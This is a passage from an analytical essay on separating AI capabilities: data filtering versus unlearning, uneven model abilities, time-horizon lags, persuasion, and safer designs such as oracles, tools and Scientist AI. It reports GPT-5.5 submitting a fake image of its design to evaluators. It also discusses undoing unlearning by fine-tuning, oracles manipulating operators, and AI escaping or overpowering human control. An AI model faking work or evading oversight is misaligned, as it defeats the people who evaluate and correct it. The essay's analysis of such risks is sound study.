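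Filtering dangerous material out of training data might also make a model worse at recognising dangerous requests, and so at refusing them. Earlier work on offensive language supports this concern, since models that had been exposed to less of it were harder to train to respond properly to it. Rathi and Radford found the reverse for medicine, where models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model.

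### Removing knowledge after training

Developers would find it cheaper to train one model on everything and remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards. Unlearning methods are designed to do this, but their effects have been much less durable than those of filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers have consistently undone existing unlearning methods with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In the medical experiments, token filtering was about ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

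The likely reason is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* quotes an earlier study that found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities almost unchanged. A little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. Removing the knowledge itself isn't easy either, because different skills can share parts of a network, as Michaud and colleagues found when they tried to make narrow systems.

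If a model has read about a subject and then unlearned it, the subject remains naturally close, and the only distance is what the developer has added. If the model never read about it, an attacker has to supply the knowledge as well as the training, so the difficulty depends on how hard the missing material is to obtain. Filtering out medicine would hardly slow an attacker who could download a few medical textbooks. Filtering would be more of an obstacle if the material were rare, secret or scattered across thousands of technical papers.

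### Are facts easier to remove than skills?

These results suggest that a dangerous capability may be easier to separate from useful ones if it depends on uncommon facts, and harder if it depends on widely useful skills. To understand a particular virus, a model needs information that seldom appears in texts on other subjects. To exploit a flaw in a program, it needs to do what every good programmer does: read code, form a theory about how the code might fail, run a test and try again.

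The results so far agree with the hypothesis:

| | Threat-related biology | Medicine | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Moonshot AI |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | Up to 1.8 billion | About 3 trillion |
| Data removed from | Pretraining and mid-training | Pretraining | Mid-training and post-training |
| Main test | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions and written answers | Building working exploits |
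| Result | Little knowledge remained | Exam scores near guessing | 81.0% instead of 90.5% |

But the studies differ in almost every other way, so the table can't show that the difference between facts and skills explains their different results. Moonshot's filter might have worked much better if the company had applied it from the start of pretraining. The biology filters might have achieved little if the researchers had applied them only to later training, after the models had trained on unfiltered data. The tests also favour the hypothesis, because multiple-choice biology questions mainly test knowledge, while the hacking tests check whether an exploit works.

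Two other findings avoid some of these problems. First, the filtered biology models could use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, so the filter had removed the facts but left the same model able to use them. Second, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with algorithms. Their models often couldn't reinvent a method they had unlearned but could write the program once someone explained the idea.

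The second is that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised an undiscovered flaw. It must have found the flaw by applying more general knowledge and skill, and no filter could have removed the flaw from its training data. A filter could have removed lessons about the kinds of mistake programmers make, but those lessons also help a model write safe programs.

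Facts and skills don't divide cleanly. Hacking depends partly on specialised knowledge, and the 9.5 points that K3.1 Pro lost may reflect missing facts, missing practice or both. Making a biological weapon takes much more than facts. Planning a long project and working out why an experiment failed are general skills that an honest biologist also needs, and a model would keep those skills if documents about dangerous pathogens were removed from its training data. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how much a model with those skills could help someone who already had the facts.

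Facts can also become easier to recover as models improve. A small model doesn't know a result it has never read, but a much stronger one might derive it from the rest of biology, or find it online and understand it without help. Filtering may therefore work less well in the strongest models than its success in small ones suggests, even though it became more effective as models grew within the range that Rathi and Radford tested.

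A fairer test would filter both subjects in the same way. Researchers could train three versions of one model from scratch, one without security material, one without threat-related biology and one with nothing removed. They would give all three the same practice in programming and science, then measure how much more training each filtered version needed to match the unfiltered one in the subject it was missing. If the hypothesis is right, the version without security material should catch up in hacking after little extra training, or be capable of it without any, while the version without threat-related biology should need to train on most of the removed text to catch up.

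## How uneven are the abilities of the strongest systems, and are the gaps closing?

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 can contribute to research mathematics, as Claude did to Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they fail most of the jobs in a test based on ordinary freelance work. This unevenness, often called jaggedness, means that a system is very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find similar or easier. It shows that general training doesn't bring every skill to a useful standard at the same time, but not how far behind the weak skills are, because a model may fail at a task it could do after a week of extra training.

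### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 30 hours, it also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. But on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, it completed only 41.3% of the projects to a professional standard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 21%.

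The index contains 240 real projects by 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, puts the best score at 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Some of that rise came from a better set-up, in which a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back. The July leader, Claude Fable 5, also had a budget of $150 per project, while its rivals had $50.

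A score of 41.3% means that in most of the 240 projects, the model's work was worse than a specialist's. It doesn't mean the model is less than half as capable as a professional, because few architects can also produce audio, and no single freelancer could do all the projects either.

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met about 65% of the marking criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

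Success also varies widely within a single field. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help between August and mid-October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A person would need programming knowledge for both. But the tasks may have differed in length and difficulty, so the 54-point gap doesn't measure the difference between the two skills.

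### How researchers draw up a profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100.

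| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things from experience and keep them. The abilities are weighted equally to reward breadth, and other weights would give a different total. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that proves famous conjectures gets the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5.

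*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, also uses ten abilities, but its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own thinking). For each ability, testers would give the same private tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The AI's score would be the percentage of those adults it beat. The paper illustrates this scoring with imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the abilities, including learning.

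They would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, instead of the model alone, so the abilities of a chess program attached to a language model would count as the model's own.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn a profile into a single number. They first compare the model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

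Extreme z values are then capped, for example at 3 and −3, so that one hugely superhuman skill doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values. If a model is equally far above or below people at everything, J is 0.

The worked example uses only two tests, a mathematics contest and a set of grid puzzles. It shows how to do the calculation and isn't meant to evaluate the models.

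| Model | Mathematics (z) | Grid puzzles (z) | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model looks smoother because it improved more on the puzzles than on the contest. But the older model had already answered about 13 of the contest's 15 questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. A perfect model would have z values of 2.50 and 1.57 on these two tests, and J would be 0.47. J would therefore fall as models approached full marks, even if their real abilities were moving further apart. To find out whether gaps are closing, researchers need tests on which the best models are still far from full marks.

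### Turning a gap into a lag

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The measure has no built-in maximum. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed it for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses published benchmark scores to estimate horizons in other domains. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Their horizons for using websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter.

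If the horizons in two domains double at the same steady rate, the lag between them is

lag = log₂(ratio of horizons) × doubling time

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two horizons. If one horizon is 32 times as long as the other, the weaker skill is five doublings behind, because 2⁵ = 32. With a doubling time of five months, the lag is 25 months.

METR estimated that software horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, which METR (2026) confirmed with a larger set of tasks. The table applies both rates to computer use, using the horizon ratios from early 2025.

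| Ratio of horizons | Doublings | Lag at 4 months per doubling | Lag at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3 | 21 months | 34 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 43 months |

METR itself estimated that computer use was about two years behind, which fits the shorter doubling time. The estimated lag depends more on the choice of doubling time than on the uncertainty about the ratio.

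When two skills improve at different rates, the lag between them depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. Suppose skill B's horizon doubles at that rate, skill A's doubles every five months, and B's is now 32 times shorter than A's. Skill A was at B's present level 25 months ago, but B will need 100 months to reach A's present level. By then, A's horizon will have doubled another 20 times.

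The formula also doesn't show why a skill is behind. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its developers examined. If that was the main problem, a better way of controlling the mouse might have closed much of the gap quickly. But METR notes that models were also weak on a second benchmark that let them read the underlying structure of web pages, so clicking may not explain the whole gap.

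Computer use has improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores can't show whether the two-year lag has shrunk, because the test is different and software skills have also improved.

Time horizons work only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This holds for programming but not for questions about videos, where METR found that the length of the video made little difference. 新智元 reports that it doesn't hold for the Remote Labor Index either. METR has also run short of hard tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This makes it hard to calculate a lag from the best software horizon of late 2026.

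### Persuasion without a larger model

Political persuasion is a dangerous capability that is only loosely tied to general ability. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's opinions moved after a conversation with a language model. Their experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues.

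Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in opinion. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and changing the prompt increased it by up to 27%. Personalizing the arguments made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

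A model's general score is therefore an unreliable guide to how persuasive it is. Still, if a little post-training or just a better prompt makes a model much more persuasive, then persuasion is close to ordinary conversation in practice, and models differ mainly in whether anyone has trained or prompted them to persuade. The experiments measured opinions among people who had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a real campaign would first have to get voters to talk to the model.

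### Why is the profile uneven?

One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Developers can't score an architect's drawing as easily as a program. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may make systems' abilities more uneven. The pattern was still visible in late 2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

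Developers would find it difficult to use another AI as the judge. The Remote Labor Index tried automated judges that had been adjusted to agree with people about older models, but they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. To judge a three-dimensional model properly, an AI has to open it in professional software and inspect it, which agents do badly. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of its design, which a judge could detect only by examining the design file, so a developer who trained on these automated judgements would reward convincing fakes.

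How easily work can be checked can't be the whole explanation for the gaps. OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing the code that runs the company's models, even though a computer can measure at least some of what matters in that code, such as its speed.

A shortage of data may also contribute. People have published a lot of text and code, but far fewer records of how they use design software, calm a patient or run a meeting. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks barely cover the main skills of either. Developers therefore have less data to train on in these fields and less evidence of what their models can't do.

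The third explanation is that language models learn little on the job. A good employee remembers a correction months later. A model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after release, so it relies on notes or on rereading earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for this kind of learning. METR's software tasks require little of it because they are designed to be self-contained, and METR compares models with people who are new to the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what someone who knows the company well does in a day.

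If a model has gaps only because it lacks practice, a developer can close them one skill at a time, and each skill may take little work to add. A model that can't learn from experience will be held back in many jobs at once, and a single advance could improve its performance in all of them. Better long-term learning would be a clear case of one general ability bringing many capabilities closer together.

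Some of the unevenness also comes from comparing AI with people. Morris and colleagues call a profile jagged only where its peaks and dips differ from the typical human pattern. Human abilities are uneven too, since almost anyone can recognise a friend's face but hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. We don't notice this because we use human abilities as the standard.

### Will the unevenness last?

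Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that AI abilities will probably remain very uneven. Some tasks are much harder to check than others, and many depend on context that is hard to give a model, such as what colleagues know but have never written down.

METR's figures support this view in part. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so if each doubling takes 196 days, the weakest skills would be more than five years behind the strongest. But METR found no domain in which progress had clearly slowed. It had data on few domains with short horizons, and said it didn't know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

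Whether a gap is closing also depends on how we measure it. Suppose the horizon is 64 minutes for programming and two minutes for computer use. After both double five times, they are 2,048 and 64 minutes. The difference has grown from about one hour to 33, but the ratio is still 32, and computer use still trails by the same amount of time if the doubling time hasn't changed. Yet for someone who needs help with one-hour office tasks, the gap has nearly disappeared, because the model can now do about half of them.

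The Remote Labor Index gives the best evidence that weak areas are improving. Its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is much faster than one would expect if the missing skills were beyond current methods. OpenAI's agents also improved at research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, completing 35% of them in October 2026, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI cautions that some of this improvement may come from its researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

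In these results, the weaker skills have improved, but so have the stronger ones. There is good evidence that AI is becoming useful for more kinds of work, but much weaker evidence that the gaps between its abilities are closing.

### AI research as a bridge between capabilities

An AI that is good enough at AI research can also close a gap between two unrelated skills by training another system in the one it lacks. It wouldn't need that skill itself, just as the engineers who built AlphaGo didn't have to play Go at a professional level.

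In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom listed six areas in which an AI might far exceed people: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He argued that an AI skilled at improving intelligence could use that skill to gain the other five. Less directly, an AI that was excellent at strategy might arrange for human programmers to improve it.

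If Bostrom is right, a system that is good at AI research could in practice be close to gaining almost any other capability, even if those other capabilities are far from one another. A low biology score would then be less reassuring if the system could train another model to be good at biology.

By late 2026 AI did a large and growing share of this research, but people still directed it. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher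 by March 2028. Its research organisation was already using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

Days of work are a poor measure of progress, because an agent can spend a day on something useless. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It based this judgment on limited access to the model and on information from Anthropic, which reviewed the text before publication.

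Uneven abilities slow this route. Suppose a research project has ten steps of equal length and AI completes nine of them instantly. The project becomes ten times faster, but further improvement at those nine steps adds nothing, because the tenth now takes all the time. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks and computing power to become the main limits on progress.

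An automated researcher would also face some of the obstacles that human developers face. It could write its own practice problems in programming or mathematics and check the answers automatically. But to train a system in nursing, it would need evidence of how patients responded to different care, and some of that takes weeks to appear however fast the researcher works. Automated research is therefore likely to produce some capabilities much sooner than others, at least until simulations of patients and workplaces are accurate enough to replace experience with real ones.

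## Which safer designs depend on capabilities staying apart?

Several proposals for safer AI would deliberately use uneven abilities by building systems that are very good at something useful but far from able to do something dangerous.

| Design | Useful ability | Ability that must stay far away |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answering questions | Pursuing goals in the world |
| Tool or planner | Drawing up plans for people | Carrying out plans without them |
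| Assistant | Helping a person with a job | Doing the whole job alone |
| Engineer without psychology | Designing machines | Understanding and manipulating people |
| Automated alignment researcher | Making AI safer | Escaping human control |

### Oracles and the step from predictor to agent

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. The case for building one is that good prediction may need far fewer abilities than an agent has. For example, a system could forecast an epidemic without being able to rent a server or hide from its operators. People can also easily check some answers, such as the factors of a large number.

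Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several dangers that Bostrom saw in oracles. An oracle might manipulate people through its answers, or simplify or control the world to make it easier to predict. People could also misuse even a perfectly contained oracle. These dangers would matter less if an oracle were hard to turn into an agent, but judging by language models, the change seems easy to make.

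A language model first learns to predict text. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could imitate agents after only this training, presumably because so much human writing describes people pursuing goals. Developers then added post-training and simple software that gives the model a task, runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the text.

The post-training can be cheap. In 2022 OpenAI reported turning GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions, using reinforcement learning that took about 1.6% as much computing as the original training. More recent projects have trained agents:

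- *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes fine-tuning a coding agent with 32 billion parameters in 40 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor). It cost about $2,000.
- *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a model with 9 billion parameters. Each run took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours.
- *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) gives costs of $24 to $108 for training agents to use websites or do tasks in a simulated household.

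We can roughly compare the cost of *SERA*'s agent with the cost of pretraining. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the starting model had read 30 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a recent model of this size, its pretraining took

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

A processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 167,000 days for this. The closeness from the starting model to the coding agent, counted from scratch, is then 1 − 40/167,040, or about 0.9998.

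These figures leave out some of the work. *SERA*'s model learned from examples that another model produced, and the $2,000 doesn't include the cost of building that other model. The 9-billion-parameter model could solve some of the software problems before its extra training. Published costs may also exclude failed experiments, as those in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* do. The strongest agents also need much more training. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining.

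Even if turning an oracle into an agent took 10% of the total cost of building the agent, that would be a small step for a company that had already paid the other 90%. GPT-3 did not become an agent without further training, so an oracle may also remain an oracle if nobody retrains it. But its design gives little protection if someone steals the model and retrains it, or if its owner decides that an agent would be more profitable.

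### Tools, planners and assistants

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, a research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded, for ignoring a safer kind of AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this kind of AI a tool and gave Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. It has no goals, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

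Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution and leave out the execution, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

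On this description, tools and agents are very close, since a programmer could turn a tool into an agent by replacing an instruction to display the plan with one to execute it. Karnofsky's proposal therefore relies on people choosing not to make that change. He accepted that someone might make it to gain power, but thought such a person would ignore other safety advice too, so he saw the remedy as security against reckless people.

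A tool's plans can also be dangerous. *Tools versus agents* imagines asking a tool how to prevent human suffering and getting two proposals, to cure all diseases or to kill everyone. Anyone would reject the second, but the harm in a long technical plan might be in a detail that the summary leaves out. Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

Gwern argues that competition pushes tools towards agency. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, improving the rest can at most double its speed, so removing the reviewer would become very tempting. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans played with the help of programs, human choices won many games at first, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing them, sometimes because of a misclick.

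Gwern gives more weight to a second argument, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. It can also do anything a tool can by taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This doesn't show how much better the agent would be. Some of Gwern's examples are also harmless because the system controls only its own calculations, as when a network chooses which part of an image to examine closely.

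The history of coding assistants supports the argument from competition. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer decided whether to keep them. In October 2023 the best model in the original SWE-bench study fixed about 2% of the real software problems it was given. By 2025 the leading companies were selling agents that could edit files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. *CrossSWE* (2026) tests agents on work that spans several code repositories, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 58% of the tasks at an average cost of 35 cents each.

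AI for programming went from suggesting code to working as commercial agents in about four years. That probably overstates the gap between the two, because the models also had to become much better at programming. Karnofsky's prediction held at first, since early language models worked mainly as tools, but tools didn't remain the default. In much of programming, AI built to assist people soon extended to autonomous work, despite hopes that it wouldn't. It is still unknown whether it would extend as easily to autonomous systems far beyond human ability.

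### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build an AI that predicts without having goals. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its design, Scientist AI, is meant to fix the problems with using language models as oracles. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

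The core of the system is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05. Two features of its training are meant to prevent it from acquiring goals.

The training data separate facts from claims. If a blogger writes that a drug works, the data record that the blogger wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug works. It should therefore learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The Predictor also learns only from a fixed collection of data, so training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. LawZero compares the danger of rewarding those effects to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come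 true.

The system can also answer a question by considering possible explanations, which should agree with its direct answer according to the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X given z)

X is the statement, and z ranges over a set of possible explanations, exactly one of which is true. Suppose the Predictor assigns a 10% chance to a flood, and estimates that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing in a flood and a 1% chance otherwise. These estimates imply that the chance of collapse is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9%. If the Predictor's direct estimate is 20%, its estimates are inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that ordinary language models have broken even simpler rules of probability, so this consistency may need special training.

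Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would increase the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that saying so would cause serious harm, so the system withholds the answer.

Scientist AI depends less on capabilities being far apart than a simple oracle does. The Predictor is supposed to understand plans, deception and manipulation well enough to forecast them. What has to stay separate is the ability to model goals and the tendency to pursue them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor:

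probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers group possible Predictors by how far they are from honest prediction. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

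Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to call a series of dangerous actions safe, and those mistakes would all have to support the same plan. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

The argument is weakest if many errors have one cause. If a Predictor had to make 20 independent mistakes, each with a 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if a single hidden mechanism produced all 20, they might be as likely as the mechanism itself. General intelligence makes this possibility harder to dismiss, because it uses the same mental work for many tasks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if harmful errors lie in directions that training hardly penalises.

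An honest Predictor would also be easy to use in an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the most promising one. The program would need a good way to come up with actions, but the Predictor would need no further training. The warning system should block dangerous uses of this kind, but someone who stole the Predictor could remove it. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

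The Scientist AI proposal also addresses Gwern's point about intelligence. Scientist AI could search databases or run calculations if this improved its answer to the current question, and separate code that people can inspect would control those actions. But it couldn't learn from the effects of its own answers, because that would bring back the incentive to steer events. This might make it worse than an agent at tasks that require trial and error.

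*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Scientist AI will suffer the same alignment failures as agents. There is little evidence either way, because the method for separating facts from claims is still a list of requirements rather than a finished algorithm. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. This is a more modest use than replacing agents, because the Predictor would only need to judge the agents' actions well.

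### Avoiding one dangerous combination

Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI in *Keep the Future Human* as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He would stop developers from combining all three and encourage them to build tools that lack at least one, even if those tools are very capable in other respects.

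How far such a tool is from AGI depends on what it lacks. AlphaGo was highly intelligent at Go and could choose its own moves, but a little fine-tuning could not have made it general, because it had learned nothing about anything outside Go. The low cost of training software agents suggests that a highly intelligent general model without autonomy is much closer to AGI. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind other AI abilities, but by late 2026 it had improved so much that METR was running short of software tasks long enough to test it.

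Narrow tools are therefore naturally the furthest from having the full set of capabilities, while tools that lack only autonomy rely more on rules to keep them that way. Aguirre proposes such rules, including limits on computing power, so his plan doesn't depend on autonomy being hard to add.

Drexler's collection of AI services is also meant to provide broad abilities without one general agent. A company might use one service to design a part, another to test it and another to order materials, while people choose the overall aims. This is safe only if a service can do bounded tasks well without coming close to pursuing open-ended goals.

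If all three services run on one general model, though, they share the same underlying abilities. Limits on time, budget and access would still help, since a model that can only submit drawings can't order materials. But the designer has added that separation, and it disappears if someone gets the model and runs it without the limits.

### An engineer that knows little of human psychology

An AI might design excellent machines while understanding very little about people. Such a system would be bad at deceiving its operators or predicting how they might try to stop it. Yudkowsky's example of disturbing a Go opponent's sleep shows that a plan involving people fails if the planner doesn't understand them.

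Training on human text makes this design hard to build, because the same pretraining run includes engineering manuals, novels, arguments and apologies. Strachan and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024 that GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, although it was worse at recognising social blunders. These tests don't measure everything involved in managing people, but they show that a general language model learns a lot about minds without specialised training in psychology.

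Filtering evidence of what people want and believe out of training data would be much harder than filtering out information about biological threats, because that evidence appears in almost everything people write. Even in a bug report, a user explains what they expected and why the result annoyed them. An engineer also needs some of this knowledge to understand what customers want.

Scientific models trained without ordinary text make the idea more plausible, because they show that great skill in a technical domain doesn't require knowledge of human psychology. AlphaFold learned about proteins and DeepMind's hurricane model learned from weather data, and neither learned how to flatter or mislead people. Evo 2, released by the Arc Institute in 2025, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA.

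So far, scientific models are specialists. An AI that excelled at engineering in general would need experience with many kinds of machines and materials. Simulators might supply some of that experience, as self-play did for Go. Users will also want to give instructions in words. If a developer connects the scientific model to a language model to allow this, the combined system will understand people, even though neither model has learned anything new.

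An engineering model that knew nothing about psychology could still be unsafe in other ways, such as by helping to design something that harms people. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data because of the risk of misuse.

### Alignment research before AI becomes dangerous

Developers could also use AI to work on alignment, if it becomes good at this before it can escape human control. In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), Carlsmith argued that people should try very hard to do so. He had in mind a "sweet spot" in which AI could greatly improve safety but would have no realistic way to overpower humanity, given the precautions people had taken.

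AI could contribute to safety by inventing and testing alignment methods, repairing insecure software, looking for signs of rogue AI, or helping governments verify agreements. Carlsmith points out that AI systems already label parts of neural networks and check other models' reasoning for signs of cheating. He considers automated alignment research the most important use, because AI will also speed up work to make AI more capable. Safety research would fall behind if it still had to move at a human pace.

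The sweet spot, when AI is very useful for safety but can't yet overpower humanity, could be very short. A sweet spot that would last two years at the present rate of progress would last about two and a half months if progress were ten times faster. Carlsmith therefore suggests that it may be the best time to slow development, because every extra month would give people more help from AI. He doesn't claim to know that the sweet spot will exist, and he warns that developers who race towards danger may not stop in time.

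Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that nobody had found a task that would stop other people's AI from destroying the world soon afterwards, yet could be done by an AI too weak to be dangerous. On this view, an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, because the work requires a deep understanding of minds, strategy and AI systems. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) wanted to enhance human intelligence first and have the enhanced people solve alignment.

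The skills needed for alignment research overlap with those needed to overpower humanity. A researcher who can recognise how a model hides its aims probably also knows something about hiding them, and a system that can secure a data centre may know how to break into one. But to overpower humanity, an AI would also need to avoid detection, keep control of enough computers and succeed against people and other AI systems trying to stop it. Better security could make this harder without making the AI worse at research. Smaller contributions from several systems could also add up, so no single system would have to solve all of alignment.

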